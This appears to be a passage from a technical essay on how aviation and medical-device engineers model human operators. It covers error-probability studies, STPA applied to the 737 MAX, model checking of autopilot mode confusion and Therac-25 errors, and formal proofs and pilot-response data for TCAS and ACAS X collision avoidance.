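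The International HRA Empirical Study compared such predictions with how real crews performed. Without knowing the results, about a dozen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how licensed operators would handle emergencies at the Halden control-room simulator in Norway. Fourteen crews each handled two versions of a burst steam-generator tube. In the simple version, one crew failed to isolate the damaged generator in time. In the other, a broken steam line hid the usual signs, and seven failed. Seven of the crews then faced a valve that was leaking while its indicator showed it closed, and none shut the backup valve within the five minutes allowed.

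The analysts were often right about what would make a task hard, and they could roughly separate hard tasks from easy ones. But their probabilities for the same task commonly differed by a factor of ten or more, and several were much too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Most methods had only one team, so it was impossible to determine how much of the disagreement came from the method and how much from the analyst. In a later US study, several teams used the same methods and their results still differed.

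Even a close match between the predictions and the Halden results would not have validated a very small failure probability. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at the same 95% confidence. The NTSB cites a 2002 FAA-industry study that found no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB thought it likely that more rigorous, validated methods existed by 2019. The Halden results support that view for methods that predict where crews will struggle, but not for methods used to justify a figure like one in 10,000.

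### STPA: pilots as controllers

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that hazard analysis should not depend on such numbers at all. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she points out that accidents can happen when every component works as specified, and that the design often causes what investigators call human error. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem.

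Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, both people and software, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they ask whether it could be hazardous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for what might cause each hazardous case. One common cause is an error in the controller's process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. Pilots' confusion about autopilot modes is a familiar example.

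On the MAX, both MCAS and the pilots controlled the stabiliser. The MCAS process model depended on one sensor reading, which a single fault could make wrong. For the pilots, "nose-up trim stopped too soon" is one of the standard entries in an STPA analysis, and it describes what the first officer of flight 610 did. A pilot might stop too soon because nothing indicates that MCAS will move the stabiliser again in five seconds. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. An STPA team that found these problems could have asked for a second sensor, a limit on repeated movements and a description of MCAS in the manual, without estimating how often pilots make mistakes.

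These problems are easier to identify after the accidents, but a Boeing engineer had raised both beforehand. The engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, and raised concerns about repeated stabilizer movements after a test flight in June 2016. According to the House Committee, colleagues decided that neither problem required a redesign. STPA might have made the concerns harder to dismiss, because each would have led to a written safety requirement, but someone would still have had to decide how much they mattered.

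STPA produces no probabilities, so engineers cannot use it to show that a design meets a probability target of 10⁻⁹, or which of two hundred scenarios deserves the most money. Its supporters reply that an invented probability is worse than none, and that engineers should remove a dangerous scenario when they can. That reply is convincing for MCAS, because the aircraft already carried a second sensor that MCAS could have used. It is weaker when the crew has to remain the last defence, because the authority must then decide how much reliance on them is acceptable.

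### What changed in the rules

The repair to the MAX mostly reduced what its pilots had to do. The FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft's return to service listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The revised software compares both sensors and moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

In 2019 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately to a failure should consider every alert that could accompany it, on other large airliners as well as the MAX. It also asked the FAA to develop validated tools for testing such assumptions, and then to require manufacturers to use them.

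Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the act requires airline pilots with varying levels of experience to be included in the evaluations that determine training requirements. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. This addresses the Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding, reported in AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's certification work on it. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in November 2024, lists closer evaluation of manufacturers' human-factors assumptions, including pilot response times, among the agency's reforms.

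A government-appointed committee had gone further, recommending that manufacturers account for multiple failures and the skills expected of crews in the safety analysis, give airlines the resulting assumptions, and check them against the airlines' experience. Feedback from airlines would be the most useful part, because it could reveal a wrong assumption before an accident happened. The FAA (2022) promised to evaluate existing regulations, policy and industry standards.

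The main change to the certification rules came in August 2024, when the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing different aircraft systems, including flight controls. According to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), manufacturers must follow the revised rules when they apply for new type certificates. Under the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer still cannot use the one-in-10,000 figure for the crew in its fault tree.

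Manufacturers have worked on the gap through the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). Its human-factors group reviewed the accident recommendations in 2023, including those on response times, and published a method for predicting flight-crew errors in December 2024. GAMA says the method covers identifying errors, assessing their severity and validating the results, which makes it closer to STPA than to THERP. In December 2025 the group added a guide to choosing representative pilots for tests. The group's guidance to industry and regulators is not binding.

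A 2022 law requires an additional check on the MAX's angle-of-attack reading and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. These changes would give a crew with a faulty sensor fewer false alarms. According to PRIA's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*, a summary on a policy-tracking site, the FAA plans to evaluate them for the new 737-10 and for the other MAX models. On 28 September 2026 the FAA had no draft aircraft-certification policies open for public comment, including any on pilot response.

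## Autopilot modes: checking a machine against what its pilot believes

The Lion Air pilots had no way to predict that MCAS would move the stabiliser again, because their manual did not mention the system. But automation can also surprise pilots who use it on every flight. An autopilot has modes, such as climbing at a set rate or holding an altitude, and the same control can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, attribute it to displays that give too little feedback and to operators who do not properly understand how the automation works. Engineers can look for both problems before an aircraft flies by comparing a model of the autopilot with a model of what its pilot believes.

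### A climb through the assigned altitude

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The researchers observed five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Everett Palmer of NASA described one of them in 1995, and several researchers have since used it as a test case.

The MD-88 autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a fixed vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. The pilot can separately arm an altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at the altitude set on a dial. If the capture is not armed, the aircraft keeps climbing. If it is armed, the autopilot switches by itself near the set altitude to another pitch mode, ALT CAP, which flies a smooth level-off. The autopilot disarms the capture when it enters ALT CAP.

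Rushby (2002) recounts the incident in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. Air traffic control had cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and chose a vertical speed of about 2,000 feet per minute. Just above 4,000 feet he switched to the airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered ALT CAP, and the display window that had shown the armed capture went blank. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of ALT CAP, and because the capture was no longer armed, the autopilot would not stop the climb at 5,000 feet. At that altitude the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

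The capture had in fact armed. If the captain had turned the wheel a second earlier, the aircraft would have levelled off as he expected.

### Running the autopilot and the pilot's belief together

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, looked for such surprises with model checking. He described the autopilot as a state machine and the pilot's mental model of how it behaves as a smaller one. Both machines receive the same events, and a model checker searches every reachable combination of their states for one in which the two do not match.

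The autopilot model needs only two variables: the pitch mode, which has four values, and whether the capture is armed. The mental model needs one yes-or-no variable, "the pilot expects a level-off". The pilot believes that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the set altitude, unless the pilot cancels it. The mental model leaves out ALT CAP, though a pilot may know that it exists and regard it as a detail of how the capture works.

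The two machines agree as long as

pilot expects a level-off ⇔ capture armed, or pitch mode is ALT CAP

where ⇔ means that the two sides are either both true or both false. With these definitions the model checker needs three steps to find a disagreement.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot expects a level-off |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing, capture not armed | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climbing, capture armed | Yes |
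| Aircraft nears the set altitude | ALT CAP, capture not armed | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Climbing, capture not armed | Yes |

In the last row, the pilot expects a level-off that will not happen, which is what the captain experienced. Rushby's 400 MHz PC found the sequence in 0.24 seconds.

The model contains no altitudes, speeds or times. It treats "nears the set altitude" as an event that can happen at any moment, even twice in a row, so it allows sequences that are physically impossible. This is safe for this kind of property because if the machines never disagree in any of these sequences, they cannot disagree in a stricter model that allows only some of them. If the checker reports a disagreement that could not happen in flight, the analyst adds detail to the model to exclude it.

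Palmer and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, had already examined the autopilot by hand in 1997, looking for mode changes that occur without a command from the pilot. They found the same problem and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude and holds it. Rushby added this repair to his model and ran the check again, but it failed in a new way. If the pilot arms the capture and then presses the altitude-hold button, the repaired autopilot disarms the capture while the pilot still expects it to be armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals, but they had not reported this conflict.

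Rushby next changed the hold button so that it only suspends the capture. The third check found a scenario in which the pilot arms the capture, gets close to the altitude and presses the capture button again to cancel it. The pilot expects to keep climbing, but the aircraft is already in ALT CAP and levels off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in ALT CAP, and the fourth check found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states.

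The fourth check passes partly because the last change also altered the modelled pilot. A single rule in the model describes how the capture button affects both the autopilot and the pilot's belief, and Rushby disabled the whole rule in ALT CAP. The modelled pilot therefore never presses the button in ALT CAP expecting it to work, though a real pilot might.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief can flip to the wrong value at any time. This produced many disagreements. He then added a light that is on whenever the capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. When he compared the two machines only after the pilot's actions, the disagreements disappeared.

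In this version, however, checking the light and acting on it are one step, so nothing can change in between. Under the same assumption, even the original autopilot would pass in the captain's situation, because the modelled pilot would see the blank window before turning the wheel and know the capture was gone. According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a step-by-step outline of the case, the real pilot looked at the mode display, but the mode changed while he was reaching for the wheel.

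### When a display shows enough

The captain's display did show the mode change, so the surprise also raises the question of how much a display has to show. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann gave a precise criterion in the early 2000s. They group the machine's states by what the operator needs to know for the task. In the climb, the pilot needs to know whether the aircraft will level off or keep climbing. A user model, based on the display and the operator's training, specifies which group the machine is in and what each action will do. The display is adequate if, after any sequence of events,

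- the user model places the machine in the right group,
- the user model includes every relevant change that the operator can trigger, and
- the machine really makes every change that the user model predicts.

A display can therefore leave out a lot. "Armed" and "ALT CAP" can share one indication if every action has the same kind of result in both. In the original MD-88 design they can't share one, because turning the vertical-speed wheel keeps the level-off when the capture is armed but cancels it in ALT CAP. The designer can either show the two states separately or make the wheel work the same way in both.

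In 2007 Heymann and Degani published an algorithm for generating displays that meet their criterion. A simplified version starts with the groups of states that matter for the task and splits any group in which the same action leads from different states to different groups. It repeats this until no more splits are needed, then gives each group its own indication. In Rushby's final design, this procedure still separates "armed" from "ALT CAP", because the capture button cancels the level-off in one and does nothing in the other. This design, which passed Rushby's check, would therefore fail Degani and Heymann's criterion if its display used one indication for both states. One indication would be enough if the button cancelled the level-off in both.

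FAA rules for large aeroplanes require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously in ways that matter to its operation, and a check of this kind could be part of the evidence of compliance. Rushby mentions that Degani and Heymann had found a situation in which pilots using an autopilot then in service could not predict the result of their own actions. But the criterion covers only the information the display makes available, so meeting it does not establish that pilots will look at the display or have time to react.

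### Procedures with mistakes built in

In Rushby's model, the pilot may press any button at any time. But most operators of dangerous machines have a procedure to follow, and an analyst may want to know whether the procedure is safe and whether it stays safe when the operator makes a mistake. Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass represent the procedure as a task model, a hierarchy that breaks each activity into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a key. Conditions specify when an activity can start, when it can repeat and when it is complete. Other rules require the operator, for example, to perform the actions in a fixed order or to perform exactly one of them.

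A task model by itself describes an operator who never makes a mistake. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) describes software that adds mistakes automatically, so the analyst does not have to guess where operators will go wrong. The software replaces each action with a small structure that allows the correct action but also lets the operator omit it, repeat it or do something else. A counter limits the total number of errors. Simple errors can combine into more complicated ones. For example, an operator who skips a step and then goes back to it has performed two steps in the wrong order.

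Bolton and his colleagues tried this on a model loosely based on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. The X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current, and a device called a spreader has to be in place to spread and weaken the beam. The operator presses X or E to choose the mode, confirms the treatment data on the screen, waits for the machine to indicate that the beam is ready, and fires. The safety property was that the beam never fires at X-ray power with the spreader out of place.

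With an operator who makes no mistakes, the model checker visited 1,648 states and confirmed the property in 0.90 seconds. When the operator was allowed one error, the checker took 44 seconds to find a violation. In that case, the operator intends to give an electron treatment but presses X, sees the wrong data on the screen, and corrects the slip as the procedure requires by going back and pressing E. The spreader moves out of the way, but the machine indicates that the beam is ready before it has changed to the lower power, and the operator fires at X-ray power without the spreader. The real Therac-25 had a very similar fault.

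The redesigned machine shows the beam as ready only once it has reached the right power. The checker verified this design with up to one error in 47 seconds, after visiting 114,708 states, and the design also passed with up to two, three and four errors. In another run on the original machine, Bolton and colleagues ruled out pressing X instead of E and allowed any other single error. The property then held, so in this model no other single error leads to that overdose.

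The number of possibilities rises quickly with each additional error. Suppose an operator can get each step of a ten-step procedure wrong in six ways, with at most one error per step. There are then 60 ways to make exactly one error, 1,620 to make two and 25,920 to make three. In benchmarks with tasks of only one or two actions, Bolton and colleagues found that both the number of states and the running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed. Checking one two-action task with 16 available actions and up to eight errors required more than the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Because of this growth, a larger computer would allow only a few more errors.

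### Which operator to put in the model

Each way of modelling the operator makes some failures easy to find and hides others.

| Human model | What the modelled operator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Anything the controls accept | Includes disasters that almost no real operator would cause |
| Mental model | Acts freely, with fixed expectations about the machine | Depends on whose expectations the analyst writes down |
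| Task model | Follows the procedure | Contains no mistakes |
| Task model with generated errors | Follows the procedure with a limited number of mistakes | Grows quickly and treats plausible and absurd mistakes alike |
| Cognitive model | Acts on goals, knowledge and limited memory | Misses behaviour that the underlying theory leaves out |

The unrestricted operator is useful for properties that must hold whatever anyone does, such as a door staying locked while a machine is running. It is often too strict for an aircraft, because a pilot can always crash it.

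Psychologists can build a mental model by interviewing individual pilots, but Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, prefer a generic model based on training material or on a plain requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle". If the machine's behaviour disagrees with a generic model, that is a good reason to examine the design, because many pilots have probably learned something similar. Agreement is weaker evidence, because pilots may believe something else. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, between 19% and 86% gave a complete and correct explanation. Explaining an event on request is different from predicting it in the cockpit, but the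 range makes it hard to defend a single mental model for all pilots and situations.

Like STPA, these checks need no error probabilities, so an engineer can repair the radiation machine without knowing how often operators press X instead of E. But the checks cannot show how likely a remaining hazard is. Estimating that requires an operator model with probabilities, such as the one used to plan drone missions.

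The number of errors also cannot stand in for a probability. If errors were rare and independent, a system that is safe with up to four errors would be unsafe only in very unlikely cases. But an operator who is mistaken about the mode may take five wrong actions in a row, each sensible given the mistaken belief. The model counts these as five errors, although they have one cause.

Timing is another gap, because Rushby's model has no clock and the method of Bolton and colleagues does not generate actions that are too early or too late. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined model checking with simulations that represent time to find automation surprises early in design. A simulation can include the aircraft's motion and the pilot's delays, but it covers only the scenarios that somebody runs.

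### Models from psychology and from data

Cognitive models are meant to derive an operator's mistakes from the operator's goals, knowledge of the machine and beliefs about its present state. One such mistake is the post-completion error, in which a person achieves the main goal but forgets a remaining step, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. Researchers have built cognitive models that a model checker can search. Unlike a task model with generated errors, these models show why an error occurs, but somebody has to write each mental mechanism into them.

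Cognitive architectures are more detailed theories, written as programs that simulate processes such as memory, reasoning and learning. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) examines whether these and other models could support the verification of future aircraft, including airliners with a single pilot. It distinguishes computational models, which an engineer can run in chosen scenarios, from formal models, which allow proofs about every situation the model covers. Cognitive architectures are mainly computational, so modeling the pilot in more detail usually means giving up exhaustive search.

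Many of the models in the survey also depend on states that researchers cannot observe directly, such as workload, trust and boredom. Wang and Pinto note that workload has no commonly accepted formal definition and that different ways of measuring it often give different results. If a proof assumes that the pilot's workload is moderate, an airline has no agreed way to check that the assumption holds on a given flight.

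Other researchers start from data. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. It predicts the choices of new participants better than older cognitive models do in almost all the experiments. But choosing between options in a laboratory is very different from flying an aircraft, and no model checker could exhaustively search a network as large as Centaur.

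Engineers could instead infer a small state machine from cockpit recordings of pilots' displays and actions, and a model checker could search it. Recordings do not contain beliefs, so the analyst would still have to infer what the pilot expected. They also contain very few examples of rare situations, and might contain none of a captain turning the wheel a tenth of a second after a mode change.

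## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs that depend on how pilots respond

Researchers have proved under which conditions the advisories of ACAS X, the FAA's successor to TCAS, prevent a collision. The proofs assume that the pilot responds in a particular way. Air traffic radars have recorded hundreds of thousands of encounters in which TCAS told a pilot to climb or descend, and these recordings give some idea of how often pilots respond that way.

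### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, the TCAS units, which coordinate by radio so that the two aircraft move apart, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's order while the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

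The advisories would probably have worked if both crews had followed them. German investigators found that the rules for handling conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now give TCAS priority. TCAS could reverse its advisories if one crew flew the wrong way, but the version then in use did not do so while the aircraft stayed at nearly the same height. A later version, 7.1, handles that case better.

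### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS predicts both flight paths by assuming one fixed pilot response, then applies a complex set of hand-written rules. ACAS X instead uses a table of scores that its designers calculate in advance by solving a Markov decision process. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe an early research version of this method from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*.

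They assign a penalty of 1 to a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Issuing an advisory adds 0.01, reversing it adds another 0.01, and strengthening it adds 0.009. Roughly speaking, the system interrupts the pilot only if doing so lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

The expected cost of giving advisory *a* in situation *s*, with *k* seconds left before the aircraft meet horizontally, is

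*J*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × min *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′)

where *C* is the immediate cost and *T* is the probability that the next situation will be *s*′. The sum covers every possible next situation, and the minimum picks the best advisory *a*′ in each. A situation consists of the relative height, the two vertical speeds, the advisory on display and whether the pilot is following it. The calculation starts at *k* = 0, where the only cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically, and works backwards one second at a time. Since the aircraft may turn or change speed, the time left is uncertain too, and the system averages the costs over its possible values.

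After 19 seconds of one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for "descend", 0.055 for "climb" and 0.046 for no advisory, so the system issued "descend". The aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. With TCAS, the same advisory came six seconds later, too late to prevent a near collision.

ACAS X turns the costs into negative scores and picks the advisory with the highest score, though it also applies some hand-written rules. When the situation lies between the table's grid points, the system interpolates between the neighbouring scores. Its choices are optimal only for the probabilities and costs its designers put in. Because the designers set those costs to trade some safety for fewer alarms, an optimal advisory can still be unsafe.

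### Where an advisory is safe

The ACAS X table has more than 29 million interpolation regions, too many to verify directly together with the continuous motion of two aircraft. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory always prevents a near collision. They then checked whether the table gives each advisory only inside its safe region.

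The pilot model comes from the ACAS X design. In it, the pilot starts to respond to an advisory within five seconds and accelerates vertically at a quarter of *g* (the acceleration of free fall) or more until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. If the advisory is strengthened, the pilot responds within three seconds and accelerates at a third of *g* or more.

To find the safe region for "climb at 1,500 feet a minute", they trace the path of a pilot who does the least that the advisory allows. In the simplest version, without a delay, this path curves upwards and then becomes a straight climb. They surround every point on it with a flat cylinder, shaped like a hockey puck, that extends 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet up and down. The other aircraft, called the intruder, is safe if at every time *t*

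|*r* − *r*ₙ(*t*)| > 500 feet, or *h* − *h*ₙ(*t*) < −100 feet.

Here *r* and *h* are the intruder's initial horizontal distance and relative height, and *r*ₙ and *h*ₙ describe the minimum path as seen from the intruder. In other words, the intruder must always be beside or below the puck. Being above the puck is not enough, because a pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires and still comply.

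Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine sudden decisions with continuous motion. They proved that no near collision can occur if the aircraft start in the safe region for the first advisory and ACAS X gives each new advisory only inside that advisory's safe region. This holds for any number of advisories and for every way of flying them that the human model allows. The basic theorem covers head-on encounters and immediate responses, and later versions add delayed responses and the third dimension. All versions assume that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and that neither aircraft turns.

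Comparing the regions with the version of ACAS X then in development showed that, in some cases, the system gave an advisory that was not safe under the theorem. A pilot could follow such an advisory correctly, within the assumed limits, and still have a near collision.

Not all such advisories are mistakes. "Do not climb", given to a pilot in level flight, changes nothing at first, but it may still be acceptable if ACAS X has time to order a descent later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also worked out larger regions, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. Checking advisories this way revealed further unexpected behaviour and suggested corrections, but it relies more heavily on the pilot, who has to respond correctly to two instructions in a row.

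### One encounter with three delays

Take again two aircraft flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from their closest approach, with one pilot told to climb at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet a minute), but now count the time the climb takes to build up. At a quarter of *g*, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach that speed. The build-up costs it about 39 feet compared with climbing at full speed from the start. If the pilot begins after *d* seconds and the intruder stays level, their vertical separation at closest approach is

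25 × (25 − *d*) − 39 feet.

| Pilot's delay | Time left to climb | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 461 feet |
| 12 seconds | 13 seconds | 286 feet |
| 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 86 feet |

The separation falls below 100 feet when the delay exceeds about 19.4 seconds. The proof covers a slightly longer period than this calculation because the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally just before their closest approach. If they close at 800 feet per second, they reach that distance 0.6 seconds earlier, when the climbing aircraft is about 16 feet lower than at closest approach.

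The theorem does not cover the pilot who takes 12 seconds to respond, but that pilot still passes safely because the encounter has enough margin. The same delay matters much more when there is less margin. If the intruder is flying level 300 feet higher and the advisory requires a climb through its height, the pilot with the five-second delay passes 161 feet above it, while the pilot with the 12-second delay passes only 14 feet below. ACAS X would normally advise a descent here, but some encounters require a climb or descent through the other aircraft's height.

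### When the other aircraft manoeuvres

If the intruder in the first encounter starts the same climb at the same moment, the separation stays at zero even if the pilot responds perfectly. The Überlingen collision was similar, except that both aircraft were descending. The theorem does not cover this case because it applies only when the intruder's vertical speed is constant.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed that assumption by modelling the encounter as a game between two pilots. In each round, ACAS X issues an advisory from a safe region, the pilot who receives it chooses a vertical acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do, and the intruder then chooses its own. Both aircraft move according to those choices until the next round. In some versions, the intruder can also change direction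 horizontally.

A proof that covers the intruder's worst choice covers a hostile pilot, a confused one, and one who tries to avoid the collision but makes things worse. The proof must assume a limit on the intruder's acceleration, since nobody can guarantee an escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

Cleaveland and colleagues identified conditions under which the pilot who receives the advisory has a winning strategy, meaning that some manoeuvre always prevents a near collision. The earlier theorem covered every pilot who complied with the advisory, but the game guarantees only that a safe manoeuvre exists, and the pilot still has to choose it. The game therefore assumes less about the intruder and more about the pilot.

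### What pilots did when TCAS told them to manoeuvre

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used radar data from about nine million flight hours over western and central Europe to see how pilots respond to TCAS. An aircraft's transponder reports each resolution advisory to the ground, and the radar tracks show what the aircraft did next. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess about an eighth of these because the transponder messages left out the required vertical speed.

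Pilots had followed 38% of the remaining advisories correctly, judging by the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. They had responded too weakly to 24% and too strongly to 5%, and had flown in the opposite direction on 34%. At 12 seconds, they had correctly followed 55% of the advisories that were still active and flown in the opposite direction on 17%.

The figure of 34% probably makes pilots look worse than they were. Most of the advisories told a climbing or descending pilot to level off, and the average vertical speed in the cases classified as opposite was above 2,100 feet a minute. TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds after five seconds and then slows the climb or descent at a quarter of *g*. A pilot who does exactly that while climbing at 2,100 feet a minute will still be moving the wrong way after eight seconds, at about 650 feet a minute.

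Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which allows for the initial vertical speed, the five-second delay and the limited acceleration. By this method, 55% of responses were correct at eight seconds, 31% were weak and only 1% were opposite. By either method, pilots complied with at most about a third of advisories to climb or descend rather than level off. About 30 advisories strengthened or reversed an earlier one, and pilots failed to respond correctly to more than half of these, though 30 cases are too few for a precise rate. ACAS X relies on such advisories to correct its earlier ones.

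The study cannot directly test whether pilots start to respond within five seconds. The radar updates only every four seconds, the time of each advisory is uncertain by about as much, and the tracking software smooths the aircraft's movements. Flight recorders would give better data, but Drozdowski and Michalski note in *What's going on up there?* (2020) that airlines typically do not share their own compliance studies. The radar data also don't show why pilots responded as they did. In many of these encounters, controllers had correctly assigned the aircraft to heights 1,000 feet apart, and TCAS gave an advisory only because the aircraft were approaching those heights quickly.

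Pilots get little practice with real resolution advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would see one about every nine years. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 1.4% could not have received one because they had no working TCAS, and another 0.6% because it was set to give traffic advisories only.

### Why an average response rate can mislead

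American data cover far more encounters. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of 400 feet a minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds, a much easier standard than Eurocontrol's. Pilots met it in 56% of all encounters and in 62% of those not involving approaches to parallel runways.

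The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, with a probability table for each. Using software, the researchers found that the two strongest predictors of a pilot's response were whether the advisory opposed the aircraft's current vertical movement and whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways. For aircraft less than a nautical mile apart on parallel approaches and descending at 500 to 1,000 feet a minute, the model gives a 4% chance that the pilot responds to "climb" and an almost 100% chance for "descend". The second figure reveals little about pilots because an aircraft already descending that fast meets the 400-foot standard even if its pilot does nothing.

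Many pilots had good reasons not to respond. The US guidance that Londner and Moss cite allowed crews to disregard an advisory if they had the other aircraft clearly in sight and could stay safely clear of it, or if they believed that following the advisory would endanger the flight. On a parallel approach, following a "climb" advisory usually means abandoning the landing to avoid an aircraft the pilots may have been watching for minutes.

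The researchers then simulated nearly four million encounters, including many that would have ended in a near collision without TCAS. They ran one set of simulations with the response probability that the model predicted for each encounter, and another with the average probability, 66%, for all of them. Using the individual probabilities instead of the average raised the estimated risk of a near collision by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did.

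Applying the average pilot response rate to every encounter can overstate the benefit of advisories if pilots more often ignore the ones that would help most. Suppose that in half of all encounters, following the advisory lowers the probability of a near collision by 0.1, and 90% of pilots follow it. In the other half, following it lowers the probability by 0.5, but only 42% of pilots do so. The average response rate is 66%, and the average benefit is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.5)/2 = 0.15. Applying 66% to every encounter gives 0.66 × 0.3, or about 0.20, which overstates the benefit by about a third. As with the miss rates in breast screening, multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because the two quantities are correlated.

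The 21% figure is less certain than the general point. Some of the lowest response rates come from recorded encounters, such as parallel departures, in which pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight, though the radar data do not include what they could see. The simulation applied those rates to aircraft flying straight at each other, where pilots might respond more often.

### Designing advisories for uncertain pilots

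One remedy is to calculate the table without assuming a fixed response. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer gave the pilot in their Markov decision process a 1/6 probability of responding in each second, including the first. The average delay is still the standard five seconds, but individual delays vary. About a third of these pilots take longer than five seconds, since (5/6)⁶ is about 0.33, so the theorem of Jeannin and colleagues would not cover them. In the level encounter above, 2.6% would take 20 seconds or more and come too close.

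If the advisory changes, the modelled pilot adopts the new one with probability 1/4 and otherwise ignores all advisories. In a more elaborate model, a pilot who misses the change may continue with the old manoeuvre, so the best policy reverses a dangerous advisory earlier. During the encounter, the system measures the aircraft's vertical speed and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of whether the pilot is following the advisory.

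They tested the resulting systems in half a million simulated encounters, using both fixed and variable pilots.

| System | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, fixed response | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, variable response |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for a fixed response | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Designed for a variable response | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 |

The system designed for a fixed pilot response did much worse when pilots' responses varied. The system designed for variable responses nearly halved the risk in that case, and performed almost as well as the fixed-response system when pilots responded exactly as assumed. It issued alerts in 12.9% of encounters, compared with 11.5% for the fixed-response system and 47.5% for TCAS.

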